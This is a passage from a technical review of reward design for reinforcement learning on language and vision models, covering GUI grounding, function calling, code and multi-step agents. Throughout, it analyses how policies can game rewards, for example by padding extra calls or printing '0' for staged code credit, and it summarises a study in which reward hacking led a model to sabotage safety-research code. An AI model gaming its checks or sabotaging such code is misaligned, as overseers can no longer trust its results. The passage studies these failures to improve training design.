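The correct size scores highest when the box is centred. When the box is far off, a larger one scores higher, as with IoU, and the incentive to enlarge it grows with distance. Tang and colleagues don't report oversized boxes, but their benchmarks would not reveal them because they check only the box's centre.

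They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 examples with each of several rewards. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 88.8% |
| Binary: centre inside the element | 87.4% |
| Binary: IoU above 0.5 | 85.8% |
| Both binary rewards | 86.5% |
| Gaussian, but zero outside the element | 88.4% |
| Gaussian with the same width for all elements | 87.8% |
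| Gaussian coverage only | 90.2% |
| Gaussian point only | 92.1% |
| Gaussian point and coverage | 93.3% |

The full method beat the best binary reward by 5.9 points. Tang and colleagues attribute the gain to dense feedback over the whole screen, and performance fell by 4.9 points when the reward was zero outside the element, which supports their explanation. But grading alone was not enough, because a graded reward with a fixed width also covered the whole screen and was barely better than a binary one.

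The binary results are also oddly poor. The centre reward applies the same rule as the benchmark, yet training on it left the model 1.4 points below its starting accuracy. That suggests a problem with the training set-up or the comparison, in addition to any lack of signal. Other settings also had large effects. When the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy with the Gaussian reward fell from 93.3% to 88.7%.

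In a test of different curve widths, a version with σ equal to half the element's size scored 91.4%. By the paper's formulas, that version is identical to the full method, which scored 93.3%. Either the paper misprints one of the formulas or two runs of the same method differed by 1.9 points. If runs vary that much, the 1.2-point gain from adding coverage to the point reward could be due to chance.

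### When hit or miss is enough

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) compared four rewards on the same task, also with a Qwen2.5-VL model. They measured accuracy on the original ScreenSpot after 500 training steps.

| Model's output | Reward | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | binary | 79.9% |
| Box | IoU | graded | 81.6% |
| Point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the centre | binary | 82.7% |
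| Point | 1 if inside the element | binary | 83.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's score from 72.6% to 82.6%. The simplest reward did best. Kang and colleagues conclude that a reward should match what the task needs.

The comparison is limited evidence about grading because three of the four rewards are binary, including the one based on distance. Halfway down the table, the output also changes from a box to a point, which is easier to write correctly than four coordinates. Only the two IoU rewards differ in grading alone, and the graded one scored 1.7 points higher. The study did not include a model trained to output points with a graded reward, which would have tested whether grading adds anything once the output suits the task.

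Small changes to other settings also had effects as large as those in the table. In a later version of the method, increasing the outputs per group from six to eight lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%. Each score again seems to come from one run, so the 0.7-point difference between the two point rewards is weak evidence that either is better.

*GuirlVG* nevertheless weakens Tang and colleagues' case against binary rewards. Its final version, trained with the binary inside-the-element reward on 5,200 examples, reached 91.9% on ScreenSpot-v2. In the *GUI-G²* experiments, a model trained with the equivalent binary reward on about twenty times as much data scored 87.4%. So most of the 5.9-point gap between binary and Gaussian rewards may come from factors other than the reward.

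Rewards are not very sparse here, which may be why a binary reward works. If every request were equally hard, a success rate of 72.6% would produce identical rewards in only about 15% of groups of six. Even on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of dense professional software where Qwen2.5-VL-7B succeeds 26.8% of the time, the same assumption gives identical rewards in about 8% of groups of eight. Real requests vary in difficulty, and graded rewards can help most on those the model never gets right, provided that the misses they score higher are closer to success.

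The Gaussian reward is weak on those requests if the target is small. For an icon 30 pixels wide, a click 200 pixels away gets a point reward of about 10⁻³⁹. Implementations add a constant to the standard deviation, and this constant is far larger than any difference between such rewards. A group of distant misses would therefore give practically no signal from the point reward, as with a binary reward.

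### Raising the bar during training

A designer can also keep the reward binary and make it stricter as the policy improves. *Vision-R1* (2025) does this for object detection by tightening its criteria partway through training. Suppose four boxes have IoUs of 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. GRPO gives them these advantages:

| IoU | Graded reward | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
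| 0.45 | −1.30 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.55 | −0.56 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 1.73 |

The low threshold discourages the worst box and treats the other three as equally good, while the high one reinforces only the best. Using the low threshold early and the high one late gives the policy an easy target at first and then rewards further improvement. *DocPO* has a similar effect on text and table scores by raising them to a growing power, but the change is gradual and doesn't create ties.

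A higher threshold also narrows the range of box sizes that pass. If the position and height are right, a box passes a threshold of 0.5 with anything from half to double the correct width. At 0.75, the width has to be between 75% and 133% of the correct one. For a box of the right size, the allowed horizontal error also shrinks, from a third of the object's width to a seventh.

A threshold that rises too soon makes the reward sparse again. A stricter threshold is also useful only where the box itself matters. For a program that has to click a button, raising IoU from 0.75 to 0.95 gains nothing if the centre of the box was already inside the button.

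## Function calls and programs: credit for getting part of the way

When a model writes a function call, another program runs it, whether or not the call is what the user wanted. A scoring program can check the function's name, the argument names and their values separately, so partial credit is easy to compute. But a nearly right call can be worse than none, because booking a flight to the wrong city costs money, while failing to book one may only produce an error message. Programs raise a similar problem, since code can run without errors and print the wrong answer.

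### Scoring a call by similarity

In *STAR*, Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained very small language models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) to call functions. They first used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's token probabilities, and then GRPO with a similarity reward.

An output that breaks the format rules gets −1. This includes calling a function that is not on the list the model was given, or using an argument that the function does not have. Otherwise, if the reference contains calls, the reward is

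R = (sum of the similarities of matched calls) / (calls in the output + calls in the reference − matched calls)

A program can match two calls only if they name the same function. Their similarity is

similarity = (sum of s over the arguments that both calls contain) / (number of arguments that either call contains)

For numbers and true-or-false values, s is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they are not. For text, s is ROUGE-L F1, which measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, relative to the lengths of the two texts. (The paper's pseudocode does not subtract the matched calls, which would give a perfect call only 0.5, but its worked examples fit the formula above.)

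Suppose a user wants two seats from Boston to San Francisco, and the reference calls `book_flight` with an origin, a destination and a number of passengers. If the model writes San Jose as the destination, one of the two words matches, so s is 0.5 for that argument and the call scores 2.5/3 = 0.83. If the model gets both cities right but leaves out the number of passengers, the call scores 2/3 = 0.67. The booking program might reject the incomplete call, but it would book the flight to the wrong city. As with TEDS, when the reference has a value, a wrong guess scores at least as high as a missing value.

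Ni and colleagues defend partial credit with cases in which exact matching is too strict. In one, a user asks whether a website runs on WordPress. The reference call contains the site's address and a browser name, "Mozilla/5.0", that the user never mentioned. A call with only the address is enough, but it gets 0 under exact matching and 0.5 under the similarity reward. In another, the model's call gives the label format as "a4" instead of "A4" and gets 0 under exact matching and 1 under the similarity reward.

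A more careful binary check could handle both cases by ignoring capitalization and optional arguments. The similarity reward only partly solves the first case, because a call that includes the unnecessary browser name still scores twice as high as one that leaves it out.

### A needless call with full marks

Sometimes the right response is a written answer instead of a function call. In the paper's example, the model has already looked up San Francisco's airport, SFO, and the user asks for its ICAO code (a four-letter identifier) and its number of runways. The model looks the airport up again. SWiRL, a 2025 method that scores each step separately, gives this second lookup 1.0 because the call is valid and fits the question. The similarity reward gives it 0 because the reference is a sentence containing the answer.

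Ni and colleagues call this reward hacking. A policy could certainly exploit this flaw, but they show only one output and its two scores. They do not report whether needless calls became more common during training with SWiRL's reward, which would be evidence of gaming.

Their own reward also scores written answers by ROUGE-L, and the same example exposes a weakness. The reference is "The ICAO code for SFO is KSFO, and it has 4 runways." A copy with the wrong number of runways shares 11 of its 12 words and scores 0.92, while the correct short answer "KSFO, 4 runways" scores 0.40. These scores come from applying the formula, not from reported cases.

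Ni and colleagues compared four rewards by training the same distilled 0.6-billion-parameter model with each one. One of the rewards, from *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), gives separate credit for function names, argument names and values. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and ACEBench, both function-calling benchmarks, do not use the similarity score.

| Reward | BFCL | ACEBench |
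|---|---|---|
| None (after distillation) | 49.6 | 39.0 |
| Binary | 51.1 | 35.7 |
| ToolRL | 48.6 | 40.5 |
| SWiRL | 51.1 | 40.3 |
| Similarity | 51.7 | 53.0 |

The similarity reward beats the binary one by less than a point on BFCL, which could be chance, and by 17 points on ACEBench. Partial credit in general can't explain the larger lead, because the other two alternatives to a binary reward scored near 40.

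ACEBench uses Python-style function calls, whereas the training data used JSON. Ni and colleagues argue that the richer signal helps a model generalise to such changes in format. That may be right, but they did not test which part of the reward was responsible.

The large lead on ACEBench is probably not due to one lucky run. A separate test tried seven distillation settings, each followed by training on the similarity reward, and ACEBench scores ranged from 47.8 to 53.0. The table uses the best of these, but even the worst is 7 points above the score for any other reward. The similarity reward also beat the ToolRL reward by 9.5 points when both started from a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

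### Two opposite conclusions

Qian and colleagues concluded that finer credit improves training, while Nvidia's *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* concluded the reverse. Both used GRPO and Qwen2.5 models.

For a single reference call with k arguments, ToolRL gives up to one point for the function name, up to one for the argument names and one for each correct value. It divides the total by the maximum, k + 2, and rescales the result to between −3 and 3. A correctly formatted output earns one more point.

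Qian and colleagues compared this reward with three coarser versions. These are the overall BFCL scores, in percent:

| What earns credit | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly right sets of names, and each value | 46.2 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| Only exact sets of names, and each value | 40.7 | 52.1 | 39.8 |
| Exact function names, and each call's complete arguments | 37.7 | 51.4 | 38.6 |
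| Only an exact match of all calls | 36.7 | 51.4 | 36.0 |

The finest-grained credit did best on all three models, but the gain varied considerably and was only 1.6 points on the larger Qwen model. Even the coarsest version kept the separate point for format, so none of these rewards is purely binary.

Part of the smallest model's gain comes from recognising when none of the available functions fits a request, which BFCL also tests, rather than from writing better calls. It did so in 56% of cases with the finest credit and 12% with exact matching. Its scores on one standard set of calls differed much less, at 78.0% and 76.4%.

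This ability seems to have been unstable. Qian and colleagues trained the smallest model with nine versions of the reward, some of which changed the weights or added credit for length. The model recognised 56% to 57% of the unsuitable requests with two of the versions, and 5% to 25% with the other seven. Each version was run only once, so good luck may partly explain which group the finest reward fell into.

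The Llama model provides better evidence. It recognised unsuitable requests equally often with the finest and coarsest rewards, but it scored 74.4% on the standard set of calls with the finest and 52.0% with the coarsest.

*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* tested partial credit on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its binary reward is 1 if the output has the required format and the call matches the reference exactly, ignoring argument order. One alternative gives 0.2 for the format even if the call is wrong, and another also gives 0.2 for the right function name.

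| Reward | Synthetic requests | Real users' requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 89.3 | 80.4 | 84.8 |
| With 0.2 for format | 87.8 | 79.6 | 83.7 |
| With 0.2 for format and 0.2 for function name | 88.5 | 76.6 | 82.6 |

The paper attributes the binary reward's lead to less reward hacking, because partial credit may make a model overfit to superficial features such as formatting. It shows no example of such overfitting and no training curve in which partial credit rose while correctness fell. Gaming could explain partial credit's lower scores, but so could a harmless distraction or chance.

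GRPO's arithmetic suggests that partial credit could do harm by reinforcing wrong arguments. If all four attempts in a group have the right format and function name, and one is fully correct, their rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1. GRPO computes the same advantages from these as from 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the partial credit has no effect. It does have an effect when the attempts differ in format or function name. If no attempt is correct and the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the last three each get an advantage of 0.58, so GRPO reinforces their wrong arguments along with their right function name.

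### Why the two studies may disagree

The two studies tested different kinds of partial credit. ToolRL's reward gives most of its points for argument values, at least when a function has several arguments. The Nvidia team gave credit only for format and function name, which are probably the easiest parts to get right, so we can learn little from its experiment about a reward that distinguishes one wrong argument from five.

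The tests also differed. Nvidia's averages cover single requests that require a function call, while the overall BFCL score in *ToolRL* also includes long conversations and requests that no function fits. On the standard set of calls, the larger Qwen model in *ToolRL* gained 2.1 points from the finest-grained credit.

The amount of data may matter too. Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples, while the Nvidia team prepared about 70,000. A binary reward provides no training signal from groups in which every attempt fails, but this matters less with more data. The Nvidia model was also larger, so it probably had fewer such groups.

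Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, removed most of these differences. They used ToolRL's 4,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and compared a binary reward, ToolRL's reward and one of their own. Theirs gives 0.4 for the right function name, a further 0.3 if the argument names are also exactly right and the last 0.3 only if every value is right as well. They trained with all the examples in each pass and also with a changing selection, made up of examples near the policy's current average difficulty and some harder ones. API-Bank, another benchmark of function calling, gave these scores:

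| Reward | All examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| ToolRL | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Liu and colleagues' reward | 66.7 | 72.2 |

When all examples are used, both graded rewards beat the binary one, so model size alone can't explain why the Nvidia team found the opposite. The published API-Bank percentages are consistent with a test of 597 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about two points. ToolRL's 3.8-point lead is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

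Selecting the examples reduced that lead to half a point, or three questions. This could be because the selection supplied more groups with both successes and failures, which a binary reward can learn from. But the lead of Liu and colleagues' own reward grew slightly. The selection also depends on the reward, because the training program estimates difficulty from the rewards the policy has earned, so the runs with all examples are the cleaner comparison.

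### How the graded rewards rank the same mistakes

The formulas differ most on calls with one important error. This table applies them to the flight booking. ToolRL's score appears as a share of its maximum, and no score includes separate credit for format.

| Model's output | ToolRL | Liu and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose as the destination | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Number of passengers missing | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
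| Right function, every value wrong | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| `book_train` with the right arguments | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Correct call, then a second booking to San Jose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues designed their reward to prevent the result in the fourth row. As printed, ToolRL's formula gives credit for arguments even if the function is wrong, so a model that books a train when asked to book a flight can earn 80% of the marks. *ToolSample* (2025), which uses a closely related reward, gives credit for argument names only if the function name is right.

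When credit depends on the function name, a policy that cannot yet choose the right function scores 0 on every attempt, so the reward does not distinguish between its attempts. Liu and colleagues' reward also gives the same score for one wrong value as for three. This avoids rewarding a policy for getting only the easy arguments right, but it also means that an attempt that comes closer earns no more than one that is further off.

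The last row shows the same flaw as the object-detection reward that let a policy add extra boxes. Liu and colleagues' formula divides by the number of calls in the reference and does not penalise extra ones. A policy that can't determine the destination could book flights to several cities and get full marks if one is right. ToolRL's printed formula allows the same trick if the extra calls use the same function. Ni and colleagues' formula also counts the calls in the output, so the second booking halves the score. Neither *MATCH* nor *ToolRL* reports a policy that padded its answers this way, and a benchmark that requires exact calls would penalise the padding.

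Qian and colleagues saw a different graded reward rise while results got worse for two Qwen models. To encourage longer reasoning before each call, they added up to one point in proportion to the reasoning's length, with full credit at a length of 512. The reasoning grew longer and the length reward generally rose, but the overall BFCL score fell from 46.2% to 33.2% for the smallest Qwen model and from 53.0% to 48.9% for the larger one. The Llama model gained 0.9 points.

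### Paying for a program that runs

Programs allow a different kind of partial credit, based on how far the code gets before it fails. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used such a staged reward for competitive programming, where a program has to read input and print exactly the right output. The best of three existing models they had tested passed all the tests on only 14.3% of problems. About 60% of the failures printed the wrong output and 25% printed nothing. Some programs computed a value but never printed it.

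To distinguish these programs from code that isn't even valid Python, Sijwali and Saha used a reward that rises in stages:

| How far the program gets | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | 0 |
| Valid syntax | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

A program that only prints "0" earns at least 0.6 on every problem, and more if "0" is the correct answer to some of the tests. Suppose a policy instead tries to solve the problems, and half of its programs crash while the other half each pass half the tests. The programs that crash earn 0.2 and the others earn 0.8, for an average of 0.5. The policy would earn a higher average reward by printing "0" every time.

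More generally, let c be the share of real attempts that crash and q the average share of tests that the others pass. Real attempts earn more than 0.6 only if

q > c / (1 − c)

If a quarter of the attempts crash, the rest must pass more than a third of the tests to beat the minimum reward for printing "0". If half crash, even a perfect score on the rest only matches that minimum. A weak policy, which most needs partial credit, therefore has the strongest incentive to print "0" instead of attempting a solution.

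The full reward gives the stages a weight of 0.6 and adds a security score with a weight of 0.4. The security score comes from Bandit, a program that searches Python code for risky patterns. A program that prints "0" contains nothing risky, so it would earn 0.76 in total. Code that does not parse seems to count as safe too, since every output in the evaluation passed the security check even though 40% to 85% of each model's outputs had invalid syntax.

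Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with PPO and tested four versions on 20 problems each:

| Version | Valid syntax | Passes at least one test | Mean total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 45% | 0% | 0.40 |
| First PPO run | 15% | 0% | 0.40 |
| Fresh PPO run | 25% | 0% | 0.40 |
| First PPO run, continued | 60% | 5% | 0.41 |

In the last row, the 5% is a single problem on which the program passed at least one test, and the 60% is only three more valid programs than supervised fine-tuning produced. Sijwali and Saha still present the row as a sign that partial credit helps a policy reach its first successes. Two of the three PPO runs produced fewer valid programs than the starting model, although the staged reward gives its first credit for valid syntax. Sijwali and Saha describe the experiment as a pilot and leave a comparison with a binary reward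 to future work.

There is no sign that the policy learned to print "0", but it would be hard to tell from the published numbers. The paper does not report how many programs printed something irrelevant. Its mean rewards also don't fit the staged formula. With a perfect security score and 60% valid syntax, the last version should average at least 0.47, but the reported mean is 0.41. The reported means would fit a score based only on tests passed. One could check for gaming by counting the programs that print the same thing whatever their input.

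### Tests, patches and database queries

An alternative is to drop the stages and give credit only for the share of tests passed. DeepCoder, an open programming model released in April 2025, also avoids this, giving a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test used in scoring. The stated reason is that with partial credit, a policy can learn to print the answers to tests it has seen in the problem statement, or to pass only the easy cases. If a problem asks for "yes" or "no", for example, a program that always prints "yes" may pass half the tests.

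olmOCR 2 also gives credit for each test passed, but its tests check separate facts about a page, so a transcription that passes half of them has probably got about half the page right. The tests for a program all check the same algorithm, so a program that passes half of them may be nearly right or may not address the problem at all.

*SWE-RL*, published by researchers at Meta in February 2025, trains a model to repair faults in existing software without running the code. The reward measures how similar the text of the model's changes is to that of the developers' changes. In the paper's comparison, this graded reward led to more successful repairs than a reward given only for an exact match. That is unsurprising, because programmers can usually fix a fault in several ways, so exact matches are rare. But a change can score highly without repairing the fault, for example by omitting the `=`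 when the fix is to replace `<` with `<=`.

Two projects from 2025 reward database queries differently. *Reasoning-SQL* combines a check of the query's result with partial credit for valid syntax, the right tables and columns, short sequences of words shared with the reference query, and a language model's assessment. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* gives 1 if the query returns the right result, 0.1 if it runs but returns something else, and 0 if it fails.

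Because that partial credit is small, a policy that writes a trivial query for every question earns only 0.1, and real attempts earn more once over a tenth of them are correct. In *SecureCodeRL*, the equivalent strategy earns 0.6. The additional credit in *Reasoning-SQL* can guide a policy that never gets the right result, but it can also penalise a correct query that uses different tables from the reference. The two SQL projects use different models and training data, so their benchmark scores do not show which reward is better.

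### When gaming spreads beyond the task

Gaming a reward for programming can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. For Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. One method was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated evaluations. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, even though it went on cheating. These tricks made failed programs earn full credit, so partial credit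 was not the cause. The study therefore gives no reason to think a binary reward would prevent the problem, and it does not show whether a model that collects undeserved partial credit would change in the same way.

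## When partial credit speeds learning and when it diverts it

Apart from some quirks in its code, TEDS gives a score of 1 only to a table that fully matches the reference, so a policy that maximised it would copy every table correctly. Training on TEDS can still go wrong because a policy learns only from the outputs it produces. If almost none of them are correct, it learns mainly from how the reward ranks the incorrect ones.

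### Two ways of being wrong

Consider an invented illustration. A model can handle a hard table in two ways. A careful attempt is exact 10% of the time and otherwise scores 0.5, perhaps because one slip in a merged heading displaces the cells below it. A safe template, with a regular grid, the easy cells right and plausible figures elsewhere, always scores 0.8 and is never exact. Their average rewards are:

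| Reward | Careful attempt | Safe template |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.100 | 0 |
| Graded | 0.550 | 0.800 |
| Graded, raised to the power 8 | 0.104 | 0.168 |
| Graded, raised to the power 16 | 0.100 | 0.028 |

The template scores higher than the careful attempt under the graded reward but lower under the binary one. Raising the graded scores to a power puts the careful attempt ahead only if the power is above about 10.3. The schedule in *DocPO* ends near 8, which is too low to do this.

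If the template scores t and a failed careful attempt scores m, careful attempts earn more on average only when their success rate exceeds

(t − m) / (1 − m)

The required success rate here is 60%. If the failed attempts scored 0.78 instead of 0.5, a rate just above 9% would be enough. An exact copy scores 1 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the reward scores the two kinds of wrong table relative to each other.

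GRPO turns this difference into updates. Suppose a group contains four templates and four careful attempts. In 66% of such groups no careful attempt is exact, so each template gets an advantage of 1 and each careful attempt gets −1. If one attempt is exact, it gets 1.63, but the three failures get −1.21 each. Anything the exact attempt shares with the failures, such as working through the merged headings cell by cell, therefore becomes less likely overall. Under a binary reward, a group with no exact attempt provides no learning signal. If one attempt is exact, it gets 2.65 and the other seven outputs get −0.38 each, which favours careful attempts overall.

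Once the policy writes the template every time, all its outputs score 0.8 and the reward teaches it nothing more.

The main benefit of partial credit, which the illustration leaves out, is that careful attempts can improve before any of them is exact. *T1* (2026) trains agents on long tasks in a computer terminal. It gives credit for each check an agent passes within a task, because complete successes were too rare at first to learn from.

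*Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a binary reward for olympiad physics problems after trying a graded one with five components. The graded reward changed the order of 14.3% of the pairs of outputs within a group, and 87% of those changes involved only wrong outputs. According to the paper, these changes favoured tidy LaTeX formatting, which a model can produce without solving the problem. In programming, *Beyond Binary* (2026) found that rewarding only the share of tests passed gave worse results than rewarding only overall success, especially on harder benchmarks. Verma recommends using partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero and making it conditional on correctness once a policy starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

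### Why a likely output can crowd out a better one

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this problem for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. Their model has one input and a fixed list of possible outputs. Each output has a number called a logit, and outputs with higher logits are more probable. If the outputs have nothing in common, the logit of an output y changes at the rate

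π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. Because of the first factor, a common output with a modest advantage can grow faster than a rare one with a larger advantage.

One of their simulations has five outputs. The right one has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. In the hardest version, the policy starts by giving the right output a probability of 5% and the mediocre one 50%. The formula gives these initial rates:

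| Output | Starting probability | Rate if the mediocre output earns 0.8 | Rate if it earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

When the mediocre output earns a reward of 0.8, its logit grows eight times as fast as the right output's. The right output loses probability at first, although it has the highest reward. In the simulation, the policy settled on the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time. When that output earned −1, the policy moved straight to the right one. Understating the mediocre output's value therefore sped up learning, which is the kind of beneficial error in the paper's title.

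The stall lasts because the average reward has risen to almost 0.8, so the correct output's advantage is only about 0.2. The formula then multiplies that advantage by a tiny probability.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the right output is rare enough at the start. If p is its starting probability, the time to reach a near-perfect reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) when the mediocre output earns partial credit, and at most as fast as 1/p when it doesn't. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks and, ignoring constants, is only about 3 when p is one in a million. But the first bound is a minimum, so the real delay may be much longer.

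The proof also leaves out GRPO's division of advantages by the standard deviation. That division should help a stalled policy, because it gives a full-strength update to one right output in a group of mediocre ones. But it helps only if the group contains a right output, which is unlikely when the policy has stalled.

The assumption that outputs have nothing in common matters even more. If the mediocre and right outputs are similar, meaning that making one more probable also makes the other more probable, partial credit need not cause a stall. If they are extremely similar, partial credit may even be necessary for reaching the right output. If making one more probable makes the other less probable, the stall gets worse and the policy may never reach the right output.

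This suggests giving credit to near misses that a model produces in much the same way as a correct output. A table with one misread digit requires nearly the same reading as a perfect copy, so reinforcing it should also make the perfect copy more likely. A grid of invented figures requires much less reading, even if its score is similar. TEDS compares only the finished tables, not the ways a model produces them.

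Some scoring errors matter little. In this analysis, training generally doesn't make an output more likely if it earns less than the policy's starting average reward, and errors on outputs that the policy hardly ever writes have little effect. Undeserved credit for a blank grid is therefore a danger for a weak model but barely matters for one that already averages 0.9.

### Learning one constraint or both

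Shang and colleagues tested the idea on language models with GRPO. They added the same pair of constraints to each of 4,000 chat prompts. One such pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. A partial reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and a binary reward gave 1 only for satisfying both.

Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct all showed the same pattern in training. When a model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while it could learn both with the binary reward. When it satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

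The easier constraint dominates at first because it accounts for most of the variance in the partial reward. If the policy satisfies one constraint half the time and the other 1% of the time, independently, the easier one accounts for 96% of the variance, so it determines most of what GRPO reinforces. But this doesn't explain why a policy would stay stuck. Once it always satisfies the easier constraint, its rewards are 0.5 or 1, which GRPO treats exactly like 0 and 1. The damage must therefore happen earlier, and it could happen if learning the easier constraint makes the policy less likely to satisfy the harder one. For instance, a policy that learns to write ordinary sentences beginning with a verb may stop producing alphabetical ones.

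The binary reward was also unreliable. In the main Qwen experiment, the policy learned both constraints in only about half the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit that teaches one constraint in every run satisfies about as many constraints on average, but it never produces a fully correct response. A team able to repeat failed runs might therefore still prefer the binary reward.

The experiments also used large groups, with 96 outputs per prompt for Qwen, 64 for Llama and 32 for OLMo. If 1% of outputs satisfy both constraints, a group of 96 has a 62% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 8% for a group of eight. Binary rewards would probably have done worse with the small groups common in table training.

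With other pairs of constraints, Qwen learned both quickly from partial credit, even though one was much easier at the start. With the binary reward, it sometimes learned neither, often because it almost never satisfied both at first. Starting probabilities therefore don't fully predict which reward will work. Shang and colleagues also cite work by Sun and others in which training began with partial rewards and later switched to binary ones. When the starting model almost never succeeded, switching worked better than using binary rewards throughout.

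Their experiments with learned reward models show how strongly a reward's effect can depend on the policy. They trained four language models on chat prompts with each of 13 reward models, and measured improvement with a separate model that stood in for the true reward. One of the 13 agreed with that model on 83% of pairs of responses. Training with it produced the largest improvement of all in OLMo-2-1B-SFT but a severe decline in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's responses to the original's in only 0.9% of comparisons. The result suggests caution about choosing any reward by its average agreement with a trusted judgement, although these reward models are not similarity scores.

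### Extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

An older theory identifies a kind of extra reward that can't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied tasks in which an agent moves through a series of states and can earn a reward at each step. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, which might measure how close the agent is to finishing. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

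F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

If γ is 1 and a household robot has to fetch a cup and then wash it, the potential could be 0 at the start, 1 once the robot holds the cup and 2 once the cup is clean. The robot earns 1 for fetching the cup and loses 1 for putting it back, so it gains nothing by repeating the two. A reward for each fetch, with no deduction for putting the cup back, would encourage the robot to keep doing both. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that don't follow their formula.

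Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving the final potential minus the starting one. All episodes end in the same final state, outside the task, whose potential the designer can set to 0. The best policy stays the best because every episode from a given start earns the same total extra reward, whatever the robot did. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the task.

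This guarantee doesn't make partial credit safe for a table that is scored only once, when it is finished. A designer could treat each token as a step and use the unfinished table's similarity score as the potential. If the final potential is 0, the extra rewards add up to the same amount for every attempt at that table. GRPO cancels that amount when it subtracts the group's mean, so training doesn't change. If the designer leaves out the last step that returns the potential to 0, the extra rewards add up to the finished table's similarity score plus a constant. That affects training, but it is ordinary partial credit and the guarantee no longer applies.

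Potential-based shaping can help algorithms that learn from individual steps, because it gives them part of the reward earlier. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for some of these algorithms, shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential to their initial Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow from an action in a given state. Shaping therefore helps them in the same way as a better starting guess. GRPO does not store Q-values, so it has none to initialize this way.

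The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. A perfect copy already gets the highest TEDS score, so preserving the best policy would not stop training from settling on the template. Shang and colleagues make the general point that a reward change can slow learning even when it keeps policies in the correct order, and that a change that alters the order can be harmless or even helpful.

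### Credit for new progress only

Tasks with many steps allow another kind of partial credit. In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. An attempt can take up to 50 steps in ALFWorld, and the reward comes only at the end. If the agent does nine things right and then fails, training penalizes every step, including the nine correct ones.

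Their method, SCPO, looks for useful steps in failed attempts by comparing them with a successful attempt from the same group:

1. The program takes the longest successful attempt as the reference.
2. A text-similarity model, which training does not update, compares every step of each failed attempt with every step of the reference. Each comparison gives a similarity M between 0 and 1.
3. A failed attempt's step earns credit only if M exceeds a threshold and the matching reference step lies beyond every reference step already used for that attempt.
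4. The credit is (M − λ) / (1 − λ), or 0 if that is negative, where λ sets the similarity at which credit begins. The program multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds it to that step's reward.

If the reference begins with opening the fridge and taking an apple, an agent that opens the fridge four times gets credit for it at most once. Without the third rule, each repetition could earn more credit. Other policies raised their rewards in a similar way, by repeating points and duplicating boxes.

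SCPO builds on GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares steps taken from the same state in different attempts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rates on ALFWorld were, in percent:

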